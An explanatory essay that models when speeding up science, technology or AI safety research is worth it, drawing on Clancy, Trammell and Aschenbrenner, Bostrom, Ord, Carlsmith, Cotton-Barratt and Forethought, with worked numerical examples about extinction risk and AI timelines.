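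Nobody knows what that future is worth, so Clancy calculated how much it would have to be worth for a pause to be the better choice. He measured its value in years of welfare for everyone alive today. Under the experts' risk estimates, a pause is better if the future is worth more than about 95 such years in the model with slowing health gains, or 470 in the simpler model. Under the superforecasters' estimates, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years in the first model, or 91,000 in the second.

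These numbers are easier to interpret as discount rates. If population stays constant and incomes grow by 1 percent a year, a future discounted at 1.4 percent a year is worth about 95 years of present welfare. For it to be worth 19,000 years, the rate has to fall to about 0.05 percent. Davidson's rate of 0.2 percent gives roughly 1,750 years, which is enough to favour the pause if the experts are right but far too little if the superforecasters are. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the choice between the two groups is a judgment.

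### When standing still is dangerous

In Clancy's main model, an extra year of science adds a year of danger because science can start the dangerous period but can't end it. The period lasts until transformative AI or some other upheaval, and scientists' work doesn't affect the yearly chance of such an upheaval.

Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the opposite assumption. In their first model the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, and it is never zero. This is a state risk, so a world that gets through a dangerous stage of development in half the time accumulates half the risk there. With A for the level of technology, the total is

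X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

where δ(A) is the hazard at each level and dA/dt is the speed at which technology passes through it. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Greater speed makes X smaller, even when the next stage is more dangerous than the present one.

A temporary speed-up helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run, with or without the speed-up. Stopping progress doesn't help either, because a constant hazard above zero is eventually fatal. In their example, a shock returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

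They expect the hazard to fall because safety is a luxury. When people are poor, they lose too much by giving up consumption to reduce a small risk. As they grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and their lives become more worth protecting. A sensible government would then spend more and more on safety, and the hazard would rise at first and later decline. The decline is fast enough for a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. With a logarithmic welfare function like Davidson's, that value falls slightly too slowly, and eventual catastrophe is certain.

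A simulation with today's hazard set at 0.1 percent a year gave a 65 percent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Several of the inputs were chosen to make the pattern easy to see, so neither result is a forecast.

### Which end of the danger moves

Much of the disagreement is about how a speed-up changes when a dangerous period starts and ends. In a hypothetical case, a danger starts in year 20, ends in year 60 and carries a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year.

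| Effect of the speed-up | Years of danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 40 | 7.7 percent |
| The danger starts a year earlier | 41 | 7.9 percent |
| It starts and ends a year earlier | 40 | 7.7 percent |
| It ends a year earlier | 39 | 7.5 percent |
| All progress is 10 percent faster from now on | 36.4 | 7.0 percent |

Clancy's main model matches the second row. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a one-year jump matches the fourth row, because the world is already in danger before the jump, and a permanent acceleration matches the last. Faster science therefore makes the world less safe if it would start a danger that only something other than science can end, and safer if the danger is already here and the same progress will end it.

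Some evidence suggests that science responds to new dangers. Clancy points out that American funding for research on infectious disease rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again over fears of bioterrorism, and that about 5 percent of new academic papers after May 2020 related to covid-19. The biosecurity experts' forecasts, adjusted to exclude worlds that AI or another catastrophe has already transformed, imply a yearly chance of an engineered pandemic of 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.13 percent after that. The superforecasters' figure barely falls, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Clancy doesn't know how much of either decline the forecasters attributed to science.

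All of this concerns state risk. If the danger lies in making a discovery rather than in having it, each discovery is a step risk, and doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk unless hurrying makes them more dangerous. Hurrying could do so if, for example, running two experiments at once is riskier than running them one after the other, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that total risk then rises.

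Good policy can offset some of this. One system that monitors wastewater for new diseases can cover many experiments at once, so it costs less per experiment when they run at the same time. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs for itself brings no such saving.

A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper, quotes the qualification that the safest rate can have an upper limit when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

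### Treating technology as one quantity

"Faster technology" in these models means that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen if it doesn't. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which improves on a fixed schedule that nobody can speed up. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite. The chance of survival is about 14 percent if technology grows in proportion to the square root of time. Above a certain growth rate, the safety factor improves too slowly to compensate, and the chance of survival drops to zero. The paper's more hopeful results also assume that governments choose safety policy well, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of this.

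Clancy limits his report to biological danger partly because AI progress comes mainly from companies outside the academic system that his grants would improve. Those grants could therefore lead to engineered viruses sooner without speeding up any AI that might help defend against them.

Separating safe from dangerous research may not be easy. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any separation would break down within a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI might arrive soon, keeping them apart for even a few years could be valuable.

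His figures suggest that aiming at safety directly would help more than speeding up science in general. In his extinction model, the dangerous period lasts about fifty years on average, so a programme that starts it a year early must cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent to leave the total risk unchanged. He assumes that an ordinary year of science would cut it by 0.26 percent, the rate at which science reduces other causes of death, which is too little by a factor of nearly eight. If work on vaccines or early detection doesn't bring the viruses any closer, any cut it makes in the yearly risk is a gain.

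## The long-term future: speed-ups whose benefits have no clear limit

Clancy asked how valuable the distant future would have to be to justify pausing science, but did not estimate its value. Some philosophers have tried to estimate it. If people eventually settle other solar systems, the future could contain so many lives that bringing it forward by one second might seem worth more than anything an ordinary charity could achieve.

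### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that every year before space settlement permanently wastes energy from stars that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He counts roughly 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and supposes that an average star could support ten billion people, which makes 10^23 people at any one time. If each lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay means that more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives are never lived.

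His higher estimate replaces biological people with minds simulated on computers. He uses figures of 10^42 operations per second for a computer powered by one star and 10^17 for a human brain. Each star could then run 10^25 minds, and the loss rises to about 10^29 lives per second.

Both estimates rest on speculative engineering, and Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. He also assumes the lives would be worth living. He leaves out the rest of the universe, partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will settle it first.

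### Ten million years of delay

These numbers seem to make faster technology the most urgent cause of all. Bostrom rejects that conclusion, because humanity might never settle space. Let N be the value of each year after settlement begins, and T the number of years it could last. A delay of d years costs N × d. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × N × T. The two are equal when

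d = 0.01 × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is only one billion years, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

N cancels out of the comparison, so it makes no difference whether a second of delay loses 10^13 lives or 10^29. The result depends on how long the settled future lasts. If it lasts a billion years, settling space a year sooner is worth as much as cutting existential risk by one in a billion. This leaves out costs, but a donor who preferred speed would have to believe that gaining a year is cheaper than cutting risk by one in a billion. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

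### If only existing people count

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which in Bostrom's version gives us obligations mainly to people who exist now. Human extinction is then bad because it harms them, not because it prevents trillions of future people from being born.

Suppose first that nobody alive today will live to see space settlement. Delaying settlement then would not harm existing people. Extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, or 240 billion years of life in total. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would therefore save 2.4 billion years of life in expectation. This benefit is very large, but work on poverty or disease could rival it.

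Bostrom then considers the possibility that some of them will live long enough to benefit, perhaps because researchers learn to halt ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent, given how badly people have forecast technology. If a person could gain billions of years of excellent life, even a small chance of it would outweigh most other things, and speed would be important because more people die before they can benefit the longer it takes.

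About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If everyone still alive when the technology arrives gains an enormous benefit and everyone else misses it, then by a rough calculation, a year's delay is about as bad for existing people as a 0.8 percentage point increase in existential risk. When future people count too, a year's delay is only as bad as an increase of one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

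### A year ahead, with and without a later ending

Bostrom's calculation assumes that reaching a better future sooner is good. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that this depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose the future lasts only ten years and its value rises from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last. If all progress moves forward by one year, the first year is already worth 2.

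| | Value of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 64 |
| A year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 54 |

If humanity's end date is fixed, a one-year speed-up replaces a year worth 1 with an extra year worth 10, a gain of 9. If the speed-up also brings the end a year earlier, humanity only loses the year worth 1.

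An asteroid or the death of the sun would end humanity on a date that doesn't depend on how fast we progress. Nuclear war, running out of resources, or a slow decline into bureaucracy and decadence would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he denies that he is arguing against progress. He complains that people who study the value of progress rarely ask whether it will also shorten the future. Historians can show that progress has made lives better so far, but that doesn't answer this question.

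The possible gain in this example is much larger than the possible loss, so a modest chance of a fixed end is enough to make the speed-up worthwhile in expectation. If that chance is q, the expected value is 9q − (1 − q), which is positive when q is above 10 percent. Ord gives the same threshold for a future whose final years are ten times as good as the present, and thinks this may be a promising way to rescue the case for progress. If the final years were a hundred times as good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

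Now suppose that humanity stays at 10 for another million years. The total rises above ten million, but making everything happen a year earlier still gains 9 or loses 1. A speed-up can therefore have a modest value even when the value of the whole future is enormous.

### Changes that grow with the length of the future

Ord sets out a general framework for this in his chapter on humanity's long-term trajectory. He plots the value of each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and asks what happens when the curve moves or stretches. He calls a one-off shift to an earlier date an "advancement" and reserves "speed-up" for a permanently faster rate. A "gain" raises the value of every year by a fixed amount, and an "enhancement" raises it by a fixed proportion.

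The table applies his formulas to a future that lasts a million years. Value starts at 1, ends at 10 and averages 9.

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All progress a year ahead, end date fixed | (final − present value) × 1 year | +9 |
| All progress a year ahead, end a year earlier | −(present value) × 1 year | −1 |
| Progress 1 percent faster for good, end date fixed | (final − average value) × 9,900 years | +9,900 |
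| Progress 1 percent faster for good, end comes sooner | −(average value) × 9,900 years | −89,100 |
| Every year better by 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 million years | +10,000 |
| Every year better by 1 percent | 1 percent of 9 million | +90,000 |
| Chance of surviving present dangers rises from 99 to 100 percent | 1 percent of 9 million | +90,000 |

If the same future lasted a billion years, every result except the first two would be a thousand times larger. This is why Ord thinks an advancement can hardly compete with reducing existential risk if humanity has a long future.

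Most of the larger changes are hard to achieve, because each counts only if it would never have happened otherwise. Most scientific discoveries would have come later anyway. Ord argues that even the invention of farming may not have changed the long-run rate of progress, since people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. Stronger candidates include saving something irreplaceable from destruction, or improving humanity's values shortly before they become permanent. Preventing extinction qualifies more easily, because nobody can reverse extinction.

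### The last year and the first

Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give the same formula for an advancement with a fixed end. They argue that the effects of our actions on the far future usually matter most, and consider faster progress as one way for a philanthropist to have such effects. The benefit of moving progress forward by one period is

length of the period × (value per unit of time in the last period − value per unit of time in the first).

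A ceiling on value limits the benefit. If no year can be worth more than 10, and this year is worth 1, a one-year advancement can't gain more than 9, however long the future lasts. Greaves and MacAskill expect wellbeing to level off within a few thousand years if the population stays near its present size and people's capacity for happiness doesn't change. That would make the benefit fairly modest. An early ceiling also limits the value of faster progress. If the million-year future reached 10 within its first thousand years, making progress 1 percent faster would add about 45 instead of 9,900.

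The answer is very different if people settle the galaxy. Greaves and MacAskill imagine 0.01 percent of the Milky Way's solar systems each with as many people as Earth, for a total of 10^17 people whose lives are ten times as good as ours. One more year of that civilisation would be worth over a hundred thousand times as much as the lifetimes of everyone alive today. If eight billion people live eighty years each, the ratio is about 1.5 million. A footnote in their paper covers the case that Ord later wrote about, in which humanity's end also comes a year earlier, so the advancement loses a year at today's level.

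"Last period" here means the last one before civilisation declines. If value peaked at 10 but had fallen to 2 by the end, a permanent one-year advancement would gain only 1. If the advancement wore off at the peak instead, it would gain 9. Ord says Bostrom had this kind of advancement in mind, in which settlement reaches its full size sooner but the stars burn out on the same schedule.

### When neither future ends

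If two futures both go on forever and every year is worth at least 1, both totals are infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer. But we can add up the yearly differences until some date T, and then see what happens as T moves further away. For a one-year advancement nearly all the terms cancel, which leaves

v(T + 1) − v(1)

where v(t) is the value of year t without the advancement.

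If value levels off at 10, the difference settles at 9. If value grows by 1 every year without limit, the difference also grows without limit. The earlier future is clearly better, but we can't put a finite number on how much better. If value swings between 0 and 10 forever, the difference swings between −1 and 9, and we can't say which future is better.

The answer of 9 also depends on stopping both counts on the same calendar date. If we instead stop each count when civilisation reaches the same stage of development, the advanced future includes every stage except the first, and the difference is −1. In a finite future, the way humanity ends determines which answer is right, but an endless future has no ending to determine it. Ord compares the usual endless models to a Ponzi scheme, because each year's benefits come from the next year's and there is no last year to take the loss.

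All these authors partly avoid the problem. Bostrom sets aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, and Ord considers only futures that end, then asks what happens as they get longer.

Infinite values can still arise when it is uncertain how long humanity will last. Suppose the chance that humanity is still around after t years is 1/t. Humanity will certainly end, but the expected length of its future is infinite. If value rises steadily from 1 to 10, an advancement that doesn't change those odds has a finite expected value, because the expected gain can't be more than 9. But cutting near-term extinction risk by one percentage point has an infinite expected value. So does cutting it by two points, and ordinary arithmetic can't show that the larger cut is better. Ord hopes that hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, can solve some of these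 problems.

### Discounting the end

Economists usually keep such totals finite by discounting. In *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord notes that comparisons between lasting changes are usually extremely sensitive to the rate at which we discount wellbeing itself. At 1 percent a year, an endless future at today's level of wellbeing is worth about as much as a hundred years at that level without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument would fail at such a rate. But the total is still infinite if value grows faster than the discount rate, for example if value grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 1 percent.

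A discount rate can also turn Ord's loss into a gain. Suppose each year is worth 1 for the first century and 10 after that, until humanity destroys itself at the end of year 1,000. Making everything happen a year earlier adds 9 in year 100 and removes 10 in year 1,000. Without discounting, the result is a loss of 1. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the 9 counts as 3.3 and the 10 as 0.0005, so the advancement looks clearly worthwhile. In this example, a rate of about 0.012 percent is enough to turn the loss into a gain.

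The person who started the Progress Forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?* suspected that Ord's argument depends on not discounting the future. It does, at least for the case where the end moves. But Ord had already replied that discounting leaves progress with a much weaker defence. Its supporters would have to say that progress is good only because society cares less about the people who live near the end, which he calls "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Someone in the thread then asked for the best argument for discounting value itself, which this defence needs.

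Ord does accept discounting for the chance that humanity won't survive, as Davidson did in his estimate for science. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, cites a risk of 0.1 percent a year from the Stern Review, a report for the British government on the economics of climate change. If the risk were that size and independent of progress, the 9 in year 100 would count as 8.1 and the 10 in year 1,000 as 3.7. Moving a year ahead would then gain about 4.5.

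Ord estimates from the fossil record that the risk of natural extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year, about a twelfth of the rate needed in the example. At that rate, natural dangers could reverse the result only if humanity were more than about ten thousand years from destroying itself.

A constant yearly risk also poorly describes a world that might become safe. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* argues that humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a stable state, which would make its life expectancy very long. Suppose the risk has a 50 percent chance of falling to zero immediately and otherwise stays at 1 percent a year. The chance of surviving a thousand years is then just over 50 percent, the same as with a constant risk of about 0.07 percent a year. With a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year, the average of the two, the chance of surviving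 that long would be below 1 percent.

### Skipping a year of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that faster progress can shorten a dangerous period is another reply to Ord. In Ord's example, an advancement removes a year's benefits but none of its danger, but he notes that an advancement could be good, even when progress drives the risk, if it also skipped the danger of the missing year.

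In the million-year example, the skipped year is worth 1 and the whole future 9 million. Skipping that year is worthwhile if living through it would have carried more than a one-in-nine-million chance of extinction. If the chance was 0.1 percent, the gain is about 9,000. Unlike the gain of 9 from a better final year, this benefit grows with the length of the future.

This benefit exists only if the danger is a state risk, which builds up over time, rather than a step risk, which comes from making a transition. Progress could also bring protection against natural threats sooner, but Ord doubts in his Forethought essay that this helps much, because there is little natural risk to remove and progress seems to be creating larger man-made risks. If natural risk were at his upper limit, getting complete protection a year sooner would be worth 90 in the million-year example, but an added man-made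 risk of one in 100,000 would cancel that.

Ord also points out that this is no longer the usual argument for progress, since it relies on a longer future instead of a better one. He says much the same of the claim that societies are more stable when their economies grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. That claim would support speeding up growth when it is at 2 percent but might count against doing so when it is already at 5 percent.

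### Betting on a fixed end

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, accepts his distinction but argues that we should act as if the date of civilisation's end is fixed. A civilisation that destroys itself has probably governed itself badly, ended early and not spread far through space. One that survives until something external ends it probably contains far more value. If both are equally likely, the post argues, we should speed up progress, because that helps in the more valuable world.

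Ord's formula supports only part of this. With a fixed end, the benefit depends on how good the final year is, so it is larger if civilisation has spread widely and governs itself well by then. The length of that civilisation's history has no direct effect. If humanity destroys itself, the loss is one year at today's level, whether the future was going to be rich or poor. The post also acknowledges that faster technology could make self-destruction more likely. In the million-year example, if a one-year advancement raised that chance by even one in a million, the loss would cancel the gain from a better final year.

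If the present year has negative value, skipping it is an improvement, even if the end comes sooner. The post mentions in a footnote that factory farming might make technology's record very bad if animals count morally. Anyone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals currently outweighs the good in human lives could therefore favour faster progress in both of Ord's cases, provided the later years are better, though few advocates of progress would make that argument.

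### Which progress comes first

Ord stresses that none of this shows that progress is worse than standing still, because he has compared the expected future only with the same future arriving a little earlier. If advancing everything turns out to be harmful, he thinks advocates of progress should promote particular kinds instead. That would be awkward for some of them, because they would have to accept that advancing the rest is harmful. For example, if advancing everything by a year is worth −1 and advancing only the protective parts is worth +2, then advancing the rest must be worth −3, assuming the effects simply add up. Nuclear weapons, climate change and large-scale resource depletion became possible only through technological, scientific and economic progress, so Ord suggests that it may be better to promote moral and institutional progress and perhaps even to delay the other kinds.

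Separating them could be difficult. Ord expects areas that move ahead to be held back by those that don't. According to the blog post replying to him, research that looks harmless can also lead to dangerous technology later. Its example is early nuclear physicists, who might have guessed that their work would lead to large explosives but learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy whole cities.

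The potential benefit is still much larger than that of advancing everything together. Ord thinks advancing all progress by one year might take roughly the entire effort of everyone alive for a year. In the million-year example with a fixed end, that one-year advance gains 9, the same as a defensive technology that arrives early enough to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

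## AI safety research that must be finished before advanced AI arrives

Much of AI safety research is meant to protect against advanced AI, so it can reduce the risk of extinction only if it is finished before that AI arrives. Finishing it a month sooner therefore helps only if the AI arrives between the new finish date and the original one, and the value of the speed-up depends on how likely that is.

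### The chance that a month matters

The formula below is a fresh derivation, not a published result, and its numbers are invented.

Let D be the date when advanced AI arrives minus the date when safety research is ready for it, in years. If D is 3, safety is ready three years early. If D is −3, it is three years late. Nobody knows D, so we give it a probability distribution and write f(0) for its density at zero, which is the chance per year that the two dates coincide. Bringing safety forward by Δt changes the outcome only if it would otherwise have been late by less than Δt. For a small speed-up, the chance of being ready therefore rises by

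f(0) × Δt.

If V is the value of being ready instead of late, the speed-up is worth V × f(0) × Δt. This resembles B × Δt in the vaccine example, with V × f(0) replacing the yearly benefit B.

Suppose D follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. (The standard deviation would be 5 if the dates of AI's arrival and safety's readiness were independent, with standard deviations of three and four years.) Safety research is then two years late on average and has a 34.5 percent chance of being ready in time. The density at zero is 0.074 per year, so one extra month raises that chance by about 0.6 percentage points. The table shows how this increase depends on the mean and standard deviation.

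| Average gap | Standard deviation | Chance of being ready | Gain from one month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years late | 5 years | 34.5% | 0.61 |
| 2 years late | 10 years | 42.1% | 0.33 |
| 2 years late | 2 years | 15.9% | 1.01 |
| 2 years late | 6 months | under 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 10 years late | 5 years | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| 10 years early | 5 years | 97.7% | 0.09 |

An extra month of safety research is worth most when the research would otherwise be finished at about the time advanced AI arrives. It is worth little when the research is far behind or far ahead.

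On the forecasting site Metaculus, 212 people at one point gave a median answer of 1 percent to the question *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* If the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of five years, this implies that safety research would finish 11.6 years late on average, and speeding it up by a month would raise the chance of finishing in time by only 0.04 percentage points. But "weak" general intelligence is an early deadline and "solved" is a demanding standard, so the forecast doesn't show that 34.5 percent is too high for a later deadline or a lower standard.

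### Delaying AI by a month

D also rises by a month if AI arrives a month later. In the main example, delaying capability progress by a month therefore adds the same 0.6 percentage points, provided the delay has no downsides and safety researchers keep working at their normal pace.

A month of faster safety research and a month of AI delay may not be equally easy to get. *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) argues for working on delay. A commenter, Linch, was partly persuaded but guessed that there were about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities, which would make buying time 100 times less efficient on average. If those numbers are right and progress is proportional to headcount, one more safety researcher working for ten years brings safety forward by 12 days, while one capability researcher leaving for ten years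 delays AI by about three hours. This comparison assumes that people leave one at a time, but a law or an agreement could slow thousands of researchers at once.

A delay can also have downsides that a safety speed-up doesn't, such as postponing AI's benefits. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but first sets out the other side's arguments. One is that if a safe AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, it is better to have it sooner, all else being equal.

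Waiting also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes. Suppose being ready cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6 percent to 1 percent, and a year's delay reduces the risk from AI by about 0.37 percentage points. If the world also faces a yearly risk above 0.37 percent from equally bad catastrophes that advanced AI would prevent, the delay does more harm than good. The biosecurity experts in Clancy's report put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at only about 0.02 percent a year. But Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely and great powers could go to war over who gets ahead.

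Safety research may also need capable models, for two reasons given by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. It is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems carry over to more powerful ones, so researchers benefit from studying powerful systems. Capable AI could also do some of the research itself. If each month's delay to AI also delays safety research by half a month, D moves by only half a month and the gain falls to 0.3 percentage points. If safety research can't advance at all without better models, the gain is zero.

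The timing of a delay can matter more than its length. Suppose models good enough for safety research appear two years before dangerous ones. A month's delay before the useful models appear pushes both dates back and may gain nothing, but a month's delay afterwards gives researchers another month to work with them. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mentions one possible plan, in which developers advance until their systems are almost dangerous and only then pause for safety work. This requires developers to know how close they are and to be willing to stop.

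### If late or partial safety still helps

The formula assigns no value to late safety research. The essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no single "AGI moment" and that no one brilliant idea will solve safety. According to the essay, safety will instead come from several layers of imperfect protection, with much of the work done after AI is already in use.

To allow for this, suppose safety research has no value if it is finished five years after advanced AI arrives and full value if it is finished five years before, with the value changing evenly in between. In the main example, speeding up the research by a month then adds 0.54 percent of the full value, compared with 0.61 percent under a hard deadline, so the change makes little difference.

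Whether the deadline is hard or the benefits are gradual matters a lot when the gap between safety research and advanced AI is nearly certain. If safety research will finish two years late, give or take six months, speeding it up by a month is worth almost nothing under a hard deadline, but 0.83 percent of the full value with gradual benefits. So if partial safety helps, there is still good reason to speed up research that is sure to miss the deadline.

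Safety research can be good enough for some AI systems but not for others. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes this with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Carlsmith names three things that help: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which tracks both the range and the frontier; and capability restraint, which holds the frontier back.

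In effect, each level of capability has its own deadline. In an invented example, the frontier starts at level 0 and rises by one level a year. The safety range extends to level 2 at first and grows by two levels every three years. The frontier passes the top of the safety range after six years, at level 6. Safety research for level 10 is finished two years late, the same as the average gap in the earlier example.

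If all safety work comes a year sooner, the developer can safely reach level 8. Delaying all AI progress by a year also makes level 8 safe, although the developer gets there a year later. In either case, the safety work for level 10 is still a year late. A lasting 20 percent increase in the rate of safety progress would finish that work on time.

The developer doesn't have to hold back at every level. It could go at full speed to level 6 and then raise its frontier only as fast as its safety range, reaching level 10 two years later than it otherwise would. But if it has overestimated its safety range by one level, every system it builds on the way from level 6 to level 10 will be one level too powerful.

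Carlsmith acknowledges that capability has many dimensions, that safety comes in degrees, and that a developer able to build a system safely may still choose an unsafe method. The last point also applies to the deadline formula, because finished safety research helps only if developers use it. If there is a 60 percent chance that whoever builds advanced AI will use the finished research, a month's speed-up adds 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.61.

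### Preparing for early or late AI

Donors and researchers usually add work to a field without knowing how many months it will speed the field up by. If research has logarithmic returns, each extra unit of work is worth more when advanced AI arrives early, because the field will have done less work by then. But early arrival may be less likely.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, weighs these two effects by comparing safety work that assumes roughly human-level AI within 20 years with work that assumes it is 20 to 70 years away. His estimates of the inputs are judgments from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and only the first estimate was made after a discussion.

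| Input | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| All work done by the deadline, late ÷ early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Today's work is probably more relevant to early AI because researchers have a better idea of what such AI will be like. In Cotton-Barratt's model of direct value, work now has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of a unit of work for early AI, relative to one for late AI, is then

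0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

His growth model assumes that work attracts more work. Both fields grow exponentially, so a 1 percent increase in the work done so far is still a 1 percent increase at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The ratio becomes

0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Early work is thus about three times as valuable as late work in one model and two-thirds as valuable in the other, mainly because only the second model assumes that a unit of work grows with its field. Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work on early AI and 300 on late AI, and the totals will reach 1,000 and 10,000 by the two deadlines. If an extra unit stays one unit, it adds 0.1 percent to the early total or 0.01 percent to the late one, a tenfold advantage for early work. If the unit grows with its field, it becomes 10 units of early work or 33 units of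 late work. These are 1 percent and 0.33 percent of the totals, so the advantage shrinks to threefold. The growth model also leaves out the factor of 1.5 for relevance.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the models err in opposite directions, and he expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more work. He also tentatively concludes that more people should prepare for early AI. The inputs allow a much wider range of answers. Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives a ratio of 0.12 for direct value, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. For the growth model, the extremes are 0.17 and 17.

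Expectations about AI have also changed since 2015. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that many researchers and decision-makers expected AGI within ten years. If early and late AI are equally likely and nothing else changes, the ratios rise to 15 and 3, and both models favour preparing for early AI. These ratios probably overstate the case for preparing for early AI, because more people work on a scenario once they think it is likely, which makes additional work less valuable.

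Both models also assume that work for one scenario has no value in the other. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *broad timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones, and better than the reverse. If early work had more than about a third of the value of late work when AI came late, and late work had no value when AI came early, even the growth model with its original inputs would favour early work.

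### Leverage when AI comes in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's research note asks a similar question about AI that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario happens, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. For work to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

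The note estimates that the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because rapid progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. It also estimates that the future would be 55 to 90 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. These estimates are rough, and Forethought says it has less confidence in the note's methods and conclusions than usual.

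A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would thus need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to have the same leverage. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve at least that reduction, partly because fewer other people and institutions would have had time to respond.

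For donors, the note favours dates closer to 2035. If AI comes in 2027, it may be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully because there is little time to hire people and start projects. A later date also gives money and communities more time to grow. Forethought cites past growth of 10 to 25 percent a year in the effective altruism community, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. As in Cotton-Barratt's models, an early deadline favours work that is useful immediately, because investments have less time to grow.

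Forethought finds longer timelines more promising for work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Such work has little value after an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is less likely if AI comes later.

A scenario's likelihood can reverse any of these rankings. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and 1 point in the 2035 scenario, and the future is 40 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario. Leverage is then 2 for 2027 and 1.4 for 2035. But if the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, it deserves more attention, because weighting by likelihood raises its leverage to 2.8, compared with 2 for 2027.

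### What a percentage point is worth

To compare safety research with other uses of money, we need a price for reducing the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much Americans should be willing to pay. He starts from the value US government agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. He points out that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

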